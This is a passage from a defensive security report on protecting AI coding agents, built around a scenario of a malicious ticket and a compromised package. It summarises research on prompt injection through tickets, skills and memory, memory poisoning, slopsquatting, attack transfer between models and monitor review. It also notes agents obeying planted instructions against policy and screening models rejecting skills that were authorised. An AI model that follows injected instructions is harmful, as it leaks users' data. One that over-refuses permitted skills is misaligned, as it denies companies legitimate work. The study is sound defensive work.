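A repository usually keeps its tests and build scripts next to the code, where the agent can edit them. The service should therefore take both from the main branch, and a person should review any pull request that changes them. The agent's new regression test for the date bug is useful, but it is part of the output, so it can't serve as an independent check.

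An agent can also pass a badly designed check without altering it. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took many of their test cases from an existing collection of vulnerabilities. They found that some of its security tests searched the source text, so a solution could pass just by including certain comments. Security experts rewrote the tests to attack the running program instead. They then pasted the lines of the real fix into the vulnerable code as comments, and kept only the tests that this code still failed.

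### Checks on the code

Each check looks for a different problem in the pull request:

| Check | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Functional tests | A fix that still crashes on some dates | Harmful code that leaves the export working |
| Static analysis | A new network call or a risky function | Harmful logic that resembles normal code |
| Secret scanning | An access token pasted into a test file | A token that the agent has encoded |
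| Dependency check | A package from an unapproved source | Malware that nobody has reported |
| Analysis of the built program | Code that the build added and the source lacks | A backdoor that looks like a normal feature |

The company can also run the new export in a sandbox and record its network connections. Saving an invoice as a spreadsheet shouldn't need any, so the leak would stand out. If the agent wrote the line to run only on the company's production servers, this test would miss it, but someone reading the change might wonder why a date fix checks which server it's running on.

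### Working code is often insecure

An agent can write vulnerable code without an attacker's help. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), over 70% of the agent-written code that worked had exploitable vulnerabilities.

Wu and colleagues found a similar problem with newer models. For each of 150 real vulnerabilities, they removed the affected code at three scales: a function, a file and a larger part of the repository. This gave 450 tasks in seven programming languages. The instructions described what the missing code should do but didn't mention security. Hidden tests checked whether the agent's code worked and whether it resisted a known attack.

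The six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that worked and was secure for only 25.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol's code worked on 89.1% of tasks and was also secure on 24.7%, so about 72% of its working code was vulnerable.

The rate for everyday code is probably much lower, because every task comes from a place where real software once had a security flaw, and Wu and colleagues favoured difficult cases. But where such a flaw is easy to introduce, passing the functional tests is very weak evidence that an agent avoided it.

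The agents did best on memory safety, where the defence is often a local check, such as making sure that data fits the space reserved for it. Across all six agents, 34.3% of the memory safety attempts both worked and were secure. The figure was 2.4% for flaws that let an attacker make a server contact an address the attacker chooses, and 0.7% for flaws that expose private information. Avoiding these last two kinds of flaw depends on rules the instructions never stated, such as who may see which data. The company could write its own tests for such rules, including one that tries to export another customer's invoice.

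An agent's own tests may not help much in finding security flaws. Kimi K3 rebuilt a feature that imports uploaded archives, wrote 33 tests for it and fixed a bug they revealed. The result passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. The agent had chosen a file reader that creates whatever program objects an uploaded file specifies, a flaw much like the one in pickle files.

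Asking for secure code helps some models. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the instructions, the share of tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol produced working, secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only 1.1 percentage points. Adding the sentence takes almost no effort, so a company may as well include it, but even GPT-5.6 Sol failed on more than half of the tasks with it.

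Existing code also affects what an agent writes. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same task in two versions of a repository, one with secure code elsewhere and one with insecure code. On 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, the share of secure results was 35.4% lower on average in the insecure version. The effect was much smaller when agents wrote a new web application next to unrelated insecure ones, which reduced the share of correct and secure results by 3.4% compared with having no neighbouring applications. Warning the agents about existing code reduced the copying of flaws but didn't stop it. An old flaw in the company's invoicing code could therefore reappear in the agent's fix, so static analysis should also cover the code around a change.

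### Packages that don't exist

Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Normally the installation fails, but an attacker can register the missing name and publish malware under it, a technique called slopsquatting. The attacker can find suitable names by asking the same models for code.

The first large study was by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!* They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open-source models didn't exist, and the models invented 205,474 different names. The team also reran 500 prompts that had produced invented names, ten times each. According to IT Brew's *why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025), 43% of the names came back every time, so an attacker can predict many of them.

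Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they suggested didn't exist, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several AI companies.

Of 2,282 invented package names, only 25 had been registered about six months later, at least one of them with malware. Suppose a company's agents choose 1,000 packages a year without any checks, and 4% of the names are invented. At that rate, fewer than one of those 40 names, on average, would later be registered.

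The true risk could be higher, because Churilov counts a name as invented only if no package had it when the model suggested it. A name that an attacker had already registered would count as real. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half the names invented by small local models already existed on PyPI, Python's package registry, as low-quality squats or lookalikes. Attackers can also focus on the names that models invent most often. However, Churilov tested models answering questions, and an agent that can search the registry may make fewer mistakes.

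*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that giving models relevant package information cut the rate of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5% across eight models, some of them very small. *PackMonitor* (2026) blocks invalid names while the model is writing. But as Spracklen and colleagues point out, checking that a package exists is no protection once an attacker has registered it. A list of packages that the company has approved is safer than a list of everything in the public registry.

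The dependency check also has to cover where a package comes from. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) tested nine combinations of model and harness by planting bad installation instructions in ordinary project documentation. The agents reliably caught obvious misspellings, but almost all of them installed packages from untrusted registries. Detection also depended on the harness, and in one comparison the same model caught an attack in all 10 runs with one harness but in only 9 of 30 with another.

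Bagmar and Saraf found that a fixed check of a package's name, source and version closed most of the gap. This check has to happen before any install script runs. For the bug ticket, the sandbox could allow downloads only from the company's internal registry, and requests for any other package would go to Dana.

### Memory entries and messages between agents

While fixing the bug, the agent might save a note that says "invoice exports must send a copy to the archive", followed by the attacker's address. The reviewer could reject the pull request and never see the note. Weeks later, another agent working on the export could read it as company policy.

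This can happen without an attacker too. *Agentic AI and the Software Supply Chain* describes how a customer-service agent could invent a policy detail, store it and then wrongly refuse many customers. A new memory entry therefore needs a holding area as much as code does. An entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "text": "Some customers write the day before the month.",
  "source": "customer ticket",
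  "written_by": "coding-agent",
  "derived_from": ["ticket-4127"],
  "status": "held",
  "expires": "2026-12-31"
}
```

The harness should fill in every field except the text, since a hijacked model could falsely list Dana as the note's author. If the agent combines several sources, the entry takes the label of the least trusted one, as in information-flow control. Later agents can then use the note as information about customers but not as permission to act.

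The expiry date limits how long a planted instruction can wait for its trigger. The `derived_from` field lets the security team roll the memory back. If the team learns that ticket 4127 was hostile, it can delete this entry and every later entry based on it. Restoring an old copy of the whole memory is simpler but also removes good entries.

Research shows that memory poisoning attacks can work, although some of the highest success rates come from favourable conditions. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites the MINJA attack, which uses only ordinary queries to the agent. Under idealised conditions, MINJA planted entries in the agent's memory more than 95% of the time and succeeded in 70% of attacks. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises another attack, which uses malicious web pages, because it requires the agent to store the same text hundreds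 of times. A memory system that removes duplicates would stop this attack.

Attackers can adapt to more selective memory systems, though. *MemPoison* (2026) presents an attack designed to survive when an agent stores only selected information, and reports that filtering out unusual text or paraphrasing it didn't stop the attack. A different paper with the same main title, *MemPoison* (2026), tests filters that check each entry before storage. Their performance fell sharply when the attack went beyond a directly corrupted entry, for example by staying dormant until a certain context appeared, or by combining several entries, which a filter that reads one entry at a time is unlikely to notice.

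Trust scores also depend on a well-chosen threshold. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense* tested a defence that gives entries trust scores and lowers the scores of older ones. The defence rejected every entry when the threshold was too strict and missed subtle attacks when it was too loose.

The simplest precaution may be to store less. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving information freely helps agents with long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities. The coding agent can find most of what it needs in the repository, so it could start each ticket with an empty memory.

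A message to another agent needs the same care, because the receiving agent will put it in a prompt. When the coding agent hands work to the testing agent, it could send only a branch name, a commit hash and a list of tests, all of which ordinary code can check. If the message also needs free text, the harness should label that text as coming from the customer's ticket, just as it would label a memory entry.

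### Review by a second model

A second model can check every pull request for problems that fixed rules don't cover. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that a separate review is worthwhile even if the same model does it. When they asked agents to review vulnerable code that the agents had written, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. The test included only vulnerable code, so it doesn't measure how often the agents would flag sound code as vulnerable.

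A second model helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Wu and colleagues' figures allow a rough check. Claude Fable 5 produced working, secure code on 113 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 111, with 62 tasks in common:

- tasks on which at least one succeeded: 113 + 111 − 62 = 162
- tasks on which both failed: 450 − 162 = 288
- joint failures expected if the two were independent: (337 × 339) / 450 ≈ 254

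GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 75% of all tasks, but on 85% of the tasks where Claude Fable 5 failed. All six models failed on the same 252 tasks, 56% of the total. Some tasks are just hard, and these figures measure how well models write code, not how well they review it. A model reviewing someone else's code may notice a flaw that it would have introduced itself. Still, a company shouldn't assume that two models that each miss 30% of vulnerabilities will together miss only 9%, as they would if their misses were independent.

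Using models from different developers may help, but it doesn't guarantee different mistakes. In *Names Can Hurt*, switching to another model from the same family fixed only 16.5% of the remaining failures, and the paper recommends pairing different families. But in Churilov's data, two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, shared 17.6% of their combined invented names, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, from different companies, shared 34.2%. A company could test possible pairs on code with known vulnerabilities and count the ones both models miss.

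The reviewing model could also read a code comment claiming that the security team has already approved the new address. Like a model that helps decide on tool calls, the reviewing model should be able to raise objections but not override a failed check or replace a required human reviewer.

### More code than people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out to double its developers' output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, each active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025. Total pull requests had grown 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

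| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. They interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that these measures miss defects and incidents.

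The figures are very weak evidence about security. Developers reverse a change when they notice a problem, but the vulnerable code in Wu and colleagues' tests worked normally until someone attacked it. The altered invoice export would also work for customers, so nobody would have a reason to reverse it. The merge rate is no better, because changes can merge more easily when people review less. The company may have avoided new vulnerabilities or merged many without noticing.

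It is also only one company, with unlimited budgets for AI tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 224 organisations and found that the human review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests than for others. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among the heaviest users of automation, however, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

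He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests can merge without a person's approval, and to track which code people no longer review. Dana's company could merge a spelling correction in the documentation after automated checks alone, but require a person to read any change to code that handles invoices. It could also limit the size of the agent's pull requests. A reviewer would probably notice an unfamiliar web address in a ten-line date fix, but could easily miss it among 400 lines.

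## Combining the controls in one deployment

Suppose Dana's company has all these controls in place when it faces two attacks in the same week. In the first, an attacker posing as a customer files the ticket about the spreadsheet export. This time the malicious instruction is in plain sight, worded as an ordinary requirement that the corrected export also send each invoice to an archive at an address the attacker owns. In the second, someone else takes over the date-handling package and publishes a version whose install script steals credentials.

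### From ticket to pull request

| Step | Control | Evidence | Decision | If the control fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dana assigns the ticket | Identity and token exchange | Dana's sign-in; the agent's certificate | Issue a ten-minute token without merge rights | The agent may hold all of Dana's rights |
| 2. The harness reads the ticket | Text cleaning and an injection detector | Hidden characters; wording; source | Pass the text, labelled as a customer's | The instruction reaches the model, as it does here |
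| 3. The harness sets permissions | Task policy | Dana's assignment and the ticket type | Allow the invoicing code, one project's crash reports, one branch and one pull request | The agent can change unrelated code |
| 4. The agent loads the testing skill | Hash check | The company's approved copy | Load it | An altered skill can steer the agent |
| 5. The agent searches crash reports | Enforcement point | Arguments; recipient; number of searches | Allow, and label the results as outside text | Customer data can leave in a search phrase |
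| 6. The agent requests the date package | Package rules, then Dana's approval | Release date; hash; changes since the last version | Refuse the two-day-old version and offer the previous one | The install script runs |
| 7. The agent installs a package | Sandbox and outbound allow-list | Files and addresses the installer requests | Block access to keys and unknown addresses | The script steals any secrets it can reach |
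| 8. The agent edits the export | Task policy and runtime monitoring | File path; system calls | Allow, because the fix requires this edit | The agent could also edit files outside the task |
| 9. The agent opens a pull request | Holding area | A clean build; tests; the export's network connections | Reject, because saving a spreadsheet contacted an outside address | The change goes to a reviewer |
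| 10. A colleague reviews the change | Human review | The changed lines and the ticket | Reject | The leak enters the product |
| 11. Customers use the export | Outbound allow-list on the production servers | Destination address | Block the connection and alert the security team | The attacker receives invoices |

The package rules stop the malicious version because it is new and has gained an install script. A valid build record wouldn't clear it, since the TanStack malware had valid build records too. If Dana needed the new version urgently and approved an exception, the sandbox would still keep her keys away from the script.

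But the sandbox protects only one machine. The pull request adds the package to the product's dependencies, so the build service, other developers' laptops and the production servers would install it too. The build service needs the same package rules and should hold no secrets while it tests a change.

The malicious ticket gets much further. Dana is allowed to assign it, the agent is allowed to edit the export, and the edit looks normal to a monitor that tracks only files and system calls. Nothing stops the leak until the holding area runs the finished code. If the leaking line ran only in production, it would pass that test too, and the reviewer would have to catch it.

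The allow-list on the production servers restricts the servers rather than the agent, so it works whether the bad line came from an agent, a package or an employee. Like the agent's own allow-list, it fails if the attacker uses an approved address, such as an account with the company's cloud storage provider.

People have to make two decisions during the run, one about the package and one about the pull request. If the company also asked Dana to approve each search and file edit, she would probably pay less attention to those two decisions. After the rejection, the security team can revoke the agent's session, delete its sandbox, remove any memory entries derived from the ticket, and search the inventory for other agents that use the package.

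### Three published frameworks

Anthropic's zero trust guide groups controls into three tiers and includes an eight-phase implementation workflow. *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), by the access-control vendor Pomerium, describes the lowest tier as the minimum for small deployments, the middle tier as the target for most organisations, and the highest tier as suited to regulated industries and national security.

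Sources name the tiers differently. Anthropic's announcement lists Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, while Pomerium, Sprinto's *Anthropic's Zero Trust Framework for AI Agents* and the Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Enforcing Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework* all list Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced. Pomerium also quotes a sentence from the guide that uses "Enterprise" as a tier name, so the announcement appears not to match the guide. A supplier that claims to meet the "Advanced" tier should say whether it means the middle or the top tier.

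The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners lists practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, but has no tiers. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) grades the agents themselves, with four levels of autonomy called Intern, Junior, Senior and Principal. MassiveScale.AI, which maintains the specification, also sells help with implementing it.

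| | Anthropic | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Cloud Security Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Cryptographic identity and short-lived tokens from the lowest tier | Unique keys or certificates, checked against a registry | Unique identifier tied to credentials and an owner |
| Permission checks | Deny by default; a fresh check on every action at the top tier | A central decision point for every request | Simple allow-lists first, automated policies later |
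| Third-party components | An AI-BOM for suppliers; signed configurations | A registry of verified components and an allow-list of tool versions | Input validation and a record of where data came from |
| Human approval | High-risk actions | High-impact actions, as designers or operators define them | Every action at Junior level; notification afterwards at Senior level |
| Most autonomy allowed | What the task needs, with stronger controls as the possible damage grows | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Independent action within an approved domain |

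They also differ on who should stop a misbehaving agent. The Cloud Security Alliance requires an automatic halt after repeated failures and a manual switch that works within a second. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Anthropic, as Pomerium quotes it, advises companies to automate "the bookkeeping around incidents, not the decisions", although Pomerium's own summary lists automatic containment in the Enterprise tier. Automatic suspension makes sense for a coding agent, where a mistake only delays a ticket, but it is riskier for an agent that keeps a hospital's scheduling system running.

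### How much autonomy to allow

The six agencies give the strictest advice. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and should consider simplifying or eliminating a repetitive process instead of handing it to an agent. Read literally, the first recommendation rules out using an agent for the bug ticket, because the invoicing code handles customers' financial records.

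Dana's company could reasonably treat an agent's work as low-risk if the agent only proposes changes and someone reads the proposals. However, human review became less common at the company that He and colleagues studied.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners allow autonomy to increase in stages. They suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Requiring several agents to approve an action adds less protection if they all run on the same model.

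The Cloud Security Alliance lets agents earn much more independence. An Intern agent can only read and report. After at least two weeks it can become a Junior, which recommends actions and carries them out once a person approves. After at least four more weeks, with more than 95% of its recommendations accepted, it can become a Senior, which acts first and notifies people afterwards. To become a Principal, it needs at least eight weeks as a Senior, more than 99% accuracy and no critical incidents. Each promotion also requires security checks, evidence of business value and sign-off from named people. A significant incident automatically demotes a Principal.

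This gives a company a definite procedure, but meeting some of the thresholds is weak evidence of security. A 95% acceptance rate may partly reflect how carefully the reviewer reads. If a Senior agent completes 200 tickets in eight weeks without a critical incident, its true incident rate could still be as high as about 1.5% per ticket at 95% confidence, assuming each ticket carries the same independent risk. And if none of those tickets contained an attack, the clean record is no evidence of how the agent would respond to one.

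The framework requires adversarial testing only for promotion to Principal, although a Senior agent already acts without approval. A company that adopts the framework should run those tests before promoting an agent to Senior.

The coding agent doesn't fit neatly into any of the levels. It runs dozens of commands without approval, which a Junior isn't allowed to do, but it can't merge its own work. Setting autonomy separately for each kind of action is more useful: the agent can use a disposable sandbox freely, needs approval for new packages, and can't merge.

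According to Sprinto, Anthropic's approach starts from the "blast radius", the total damage a compromised agent could do through all its tools combined. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy security chief, argues in *Zero risk isn't the job* against simply refusing requests to use agents, because employees then adopt them without any monitoring. Anthropic sells agents, but his argument is still a fair warning to a company that adopts the agencies' strict limit without checking whether employees follow it.

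### Does a control make an attack impossible or just tedious?

Anthropic proposes asking whether each control makes an attack "impossible, or just tedious". Rate limits, unusual port numbers and codes sent by text message slow attackers down. An attacker using AI can repeat boring steps with little effort, so slowing the attack may not prevent it. Anthropic prefers controls that remove a capability, such as credentials tied to hardware or a network with no route to the target.

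How much a control helps depends on the attack. A hash check makes it practically impossible to replace an approved skill with an altered copy, but it doesn't help if the reviewer approved a malicious skill. An injection detector only makes attacks tedious, because an attacker can keep rewording the instruction.

*Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test* argues that bearer tokens fail the test, which exposes a weakness in Anthropic's own baseline. Shortening a bearer token's lifetime only gives a thief less time to use it, so key-bound tokens are the better choice.

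*Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a critical review of the guide, objects that attackers pay for computation too. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the expected cost of one success is:

expected cost = *c* / *p*

Suppose an attempt to reword the ticket costs $0.20 and one in 500 gets past the detector. A success then costs $100 on average. A detector that lets through one in 5,000 raises the cost to $1,000. This would deter someone who wants a few invoices but not someone hoping to redirect a $50,000 payment. At $0.20 each, ten attempts cost $2 and 10,000 cost $2,000, although Sprinto claims that 10,000 cost an AI-assisted attacker little more than ten. Repeated attempts also give the company more chances to notice the attacker.

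The review accepts that the test is probably accurate enough for now and calls it the most useful part of the guide. But a company shouldn't use it to reject every control that only slows an attack. Human review fails the test because people make mistakes, but according to Pomerium, the guide describes human approval as essential for consequential actions. Logs and monitoring don't make an attack impossible either, but they can shorten it. The test is most useful for choosing which control to rely on against the worst outcomes.

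### What critics say about Anthropic's guide

*Zero Trust, Zero Citations* calls the security content competent but criticizes the guide for having no named authors or references. It also faults the guide's history, which traces zero trust to a 1994 doctoral thesis and then skips to NIST's 2020 publication, leaving out the Jericho Forum and Kindervag. The guide says that all US federal agencies must adopt zero trust by 2027, but according to the review, civilian agencies had initial objectives for 2024, and the 2027 deadline covers 91 activities at the Department of Defense.

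None of this affects whether a sandbox or a short-lived token works. The missing references matter more for the guide's claims about attackers' speed and costs, because the guide uses those claims to justify its strictest controls.

Rosenquist, in *Anthropic AI Security Framework is a Start but Fails to Deliver*, considers the plan unrealistic. Without giving figures, he points to its cost, the disruption to business, incompatible products and the risk that the controls will be out of date by the time a company installs them. Pomerium replies in effect that most of the building blocks, such as OAuth and version control, already exist in mature security programmes. That is true of large companies, but a five-person firm may have no security programme. A note at the end of Rosenquist's article calls for independent mapping of the controls and testing by simulated attackers.

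*Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* argues that the guide secures the agent but doesn't settle who authorises each action. It proposes short-lived grants for specific operations, such as running the unit tests in one repository for the next five minutes. The criticism seems overstated, because the top tier in Pomerium's summary requires a new authorisation decision for every action. But the middle tier, which most organisations are supposed to aim for, doesn't require this. A company whose agent can make payments should check each payment even if it hasn't reached the top tier.

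According to Pomerium, the guide advises companies to let signed infrastructure updates from trusted suppliers install automatically wherever they can tolerate an outage, because delay is now the main risk. This suits urgent security fixes, but applying it to every package a coding agent uses would remove the waiting period for new releases.

### How far organisations have got

Coding agents have spread quickly. Canzanese's *Beyond Shadow AI*, written for the security vendor Netskope, reports that 75% of organisations use Claude Code and 58% use Codex, up from negligible levels a year earlier.

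Netskope's *AI Risk and Readiness Report 2026* finds that controls lag behind. The report is a survey of 1,253 cybersecurity professionals that Cybersecurity Insiders produced under Netskope's brand. Raconteur, in an article that ends by promoting Netskope, reports that 9% of organisations can intervene before an agent completes a harmful action, 24% can block some actions, 35% discover harmful actions in logs afterwards, and 32% have no visibility. The article also says that 91% cannot stop an agent before it acts, but this includes the 24% that can block some actions.

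The survey also found that 62% of organisations apply zero trust to AI in some form, while 65% said their zero trust controls cannot secure non-human identities. Both can be true if companies have applied to agents the rules they wrote for employees. Some 37% reported operational problems involving agents in the past year, and 8% had outages or corrupted data.

Other surveys point in the same direction. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) covers a survey that, according to Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026), the vendor Aembit commissioned. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) surveyed more than 300 security executives. A company with something to sell was behind each survey:

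| Survey | Sponsor's business | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, paid for by Token Security | Security for agents' identities | 82% of organisations have agents they didn't know about (418 responses) |
| Cloud Security Alliance, with Zenity | Security for AI agents | 47% had a security incident involving an agent in the past year (445 responses) |
| Cloud Security Alliance, commissioned by Aembit | Access management for software | 68% cannot clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's |
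| Cloud Security Alliance, with Strata | Identity management | 44% use or plan to use static API keys for agents |
| Okta | Identity management | Fewer than half of security chiefs can confidently say where their agents are and what they may do |

Token Security also helped write its questionnaire. Each sponsor benefits if readers conclude that agents are out of control, and people who already worry about agents may be more likely to respond. The percentages are therefore rough, but the gaps they describe are basic. A static API key, for example, doesn't meet even the lowest tier in Anthropic's guide.

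These surveys record which controls companies have, not how well the controls work together. The joint guidance and the Agentic Trust Framework don't include measurements of the combined controls in production either. The closest evidence is the Cloud Security Alliance's account of an unnamed healthcare IT team. The team let an agent observe for two weeks and then propose fixes for four weeks, and staff approved more than 95% of the proposals unchanged. There was no comparison group, and the account doesn't mention any attacks on the agent.

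The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that current evaluations only partly capture real conditions. Controls such as Progent and AEGIS have been tested individually, but different controls may fail in the same cases. A company could measure their combined effect by planting harmless test instructions in real tickets and comparing how far the instructions get with different controls switched on.

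### What a small team should adopt first

A team of five developers with one coding agent needs controls that work without anyone watching them. A sensible order would be:

1. Give the agent its own account with no right to merge. This is mostly a matter of settings, and it puts a person between the agent and the product.
2. Turn on the harness's sandbox, keep keys out of it and allow connections only to the sites the agent needs. Some builds will fail until the list is right, but the developers should have fewer permission requests to answer.
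3. Replace static API keys with short-lived tokens for a single repository, so that a stolen credential soon stops working.
4. Pin packages by hash and wait a few days before adopting new releases, except for urgent security fixes.
5. Require a person to read changes to sensitive code, and run secret scanning and a dependency check on everything.
6. Restrict outbound connections from the production servers. This takes longer because someone has to find out which connections the product needs.

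This order differs from the published ones. Pomerium's summary puts separate sandboxes for each agent in the middle tier. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests a five-week build that adds access limits in week four, after identity, data checks and monitoring. For a small team, the sandbox should come earlier because it blocks attacks overnight, when an alert may go unread.

The team can postpone SPIRE, information-flow labels and kernel monitoring until it has someone to maintain them. It can also avoid some risks by writing its own short testing skill and disconnecting MCP servers it rarely uses.

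### What a large company should adopt first

A company with hundreds of developers should also start with sandboxes and merge restrictions, which it can often apply to everyone through central settings. It then needs to find its agents, since it can't revoke the access of one it doesn't know about. Sprinto recommends listing every agent, including unofficial ones, with the systems it can reach and the credentials it holds, then tightening controls, starting with the agents that could do the most damage.

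Workload identity and token exchange should come next, because the later controls depend on them. Setting them up takes specialist work, but the company only has to do it once.

The company can then route tool calls through a shared decision point, starting with agents that can send money, delete records or contact customers. If the decision point only logs calls for a few weeks, the company can see which legitimate ones the policy would have blocked. An internal package registry is also more worthwhile at this size, because one review of a package or skill can serve every team.

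Before buying more detection software, the company should measure how long staff take to notice an anomaly and what share of alerts they investigate. Pomerium singles out these two measurements from Anthropic's guide. If staff investigate only a third of the alerts they have now, another detector may just produce more alerts that nobody investigates.

The company should give the agent more autonomy last, one type of task at a time. Spelling corrections in documentation could be the first changes to merge without a person's approval, once planted attacks have failed to get anything else merged that way. The company should repeat those attacks whenever it changes the agent's model, tools or skills.

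## Where an agent's changing behaviour outruns the checks

When Dana's company approved the regression-test skill, it approved one version of a text file, for one model, in one repository. A few months later, the company may have moved its agents to a cheaper model, a colleague may have installed an update from the skill's author, and another team may be running the skill next to payroll data. The register still lists the skill as approved, although nobody has checked these new combinations of version, model and repository. The agent also picks tools, opens pages and writes scripts that nobody had seen when the task began.

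### The same instruction under two policies

The same instruction can be routine at one company and enable theft at another. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for making presentations with one extra line that tells the agent to upload a backup of every changed document to a central server. The agent should obey if the company runs that server and wants the backups, but if a stranger runs it, the agent is giving away the company's documents.

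Schmotz and colleagues tested agents on 41 instructions of this kind, running each one with no policy, with a policy that authorised the action and with a policy that forbade it. With no policy, the share of instructions that agents carried out ranged from 41.0% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 79.0% (Gemini 3 Flash). Forbidding the action did not reliably prevent it. Averaged over three of the models, agents followed the instruction 43.1% of the time when the policy authorised it and 26.1% when the policy forbade it.

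Language models that screened the skills recommended 88% to 99% of the clean ones and caught most of the altered ones, but most of the models kept rejecting a skill even after the policy had authorised the extra instruction. A company that relied on one of these models would lose skills it had good reason to use.

In the backup example, an outbound allow-list can decide whether to permit the transfer without interpreting the text, unless the address is approved but this particular document may not be allowed to go there.

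Even a small edit can change the result. When Schmotz and colleagues tried each plainly harmful instruction in five places in the same file, at least one placement worked on GPT-5.2 for 38.9% of the instructions, compared with 18.3% in single runs. The comparison is rough because the two sets of instructions differed. Changing the user's task made no significant difference, which is somewhat encouraging for a company that wants one review to cover many tickets.

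### Why an attack works on one model and fails on another

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. They then took 2,679 of the successful attacks and reran them on all 13 models and two others. The results depended on which model each attack had first beaten:

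| Attack first worked on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Not a transfer | 44–81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5; 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

A skill that hijacks a Qwen agent could therefore look harmless in a test on Claude Opus 4.5. The top row is based on only 44 attacks, but *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same asymmetry: injections that succeeded against GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses can develop the attack against the strongest model and expect it to work on many of the others.

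One reason for the difference is that some models have learned in training to resist obvious commands. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) studied text hidden in scientific papers to sway AI reviewers. Overt commands that strongly affected DeepSeek raised GPT-5's scores by only 0.15 points, while the longer prompts that GPT-5 wrote raised DeepSeek's by 2.72. Another reason is that each family of models uses its own markers to separate the user's words from other text. *ChatInject* (2025) found that injected text works better the more closely it resembles the target's format.

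Attacks can also fail when repeated on a model they previously worked on. In Dziemian and colleagues' reruns, attacks that had worked on a Claude or GPT model worked on the same model again in at least half of cases, but not always. If an attack works half the time, a single test run has a 50% chance of missing it, while five independent runs have about a 3% chance of all missing it.

The competition used models that are now about a year old, and its attackers could see the whole conversation, which real attackers usually can't. A newer comparison still shows a wide gap between models. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios, ten times each, on agents without extra safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic commissioned the test,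 so an independent repeat would be useful, but the practical advice doesn't depend on which model did best. A company should test a skill several times on the model that will run it, and test it again after changing the model. If the harness gives small jobs to a cheaper model, the company should test the skill on that model too.

### A tool that changed after three calls

Security engineers use "time of check to time of use" for the gap in which something can change after a program checks it and before the program acts on it. Agents have many such gaps because the model has to read each result before it chooses the next call.

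Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for these gaps in 66 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo. In 56 of them, the agent read something at one step and relied on it at a later step without checking it again. This count doesn't measure how often attackers exploit the gap. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites work on the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents, where a page could change between the agent's plan and its click.

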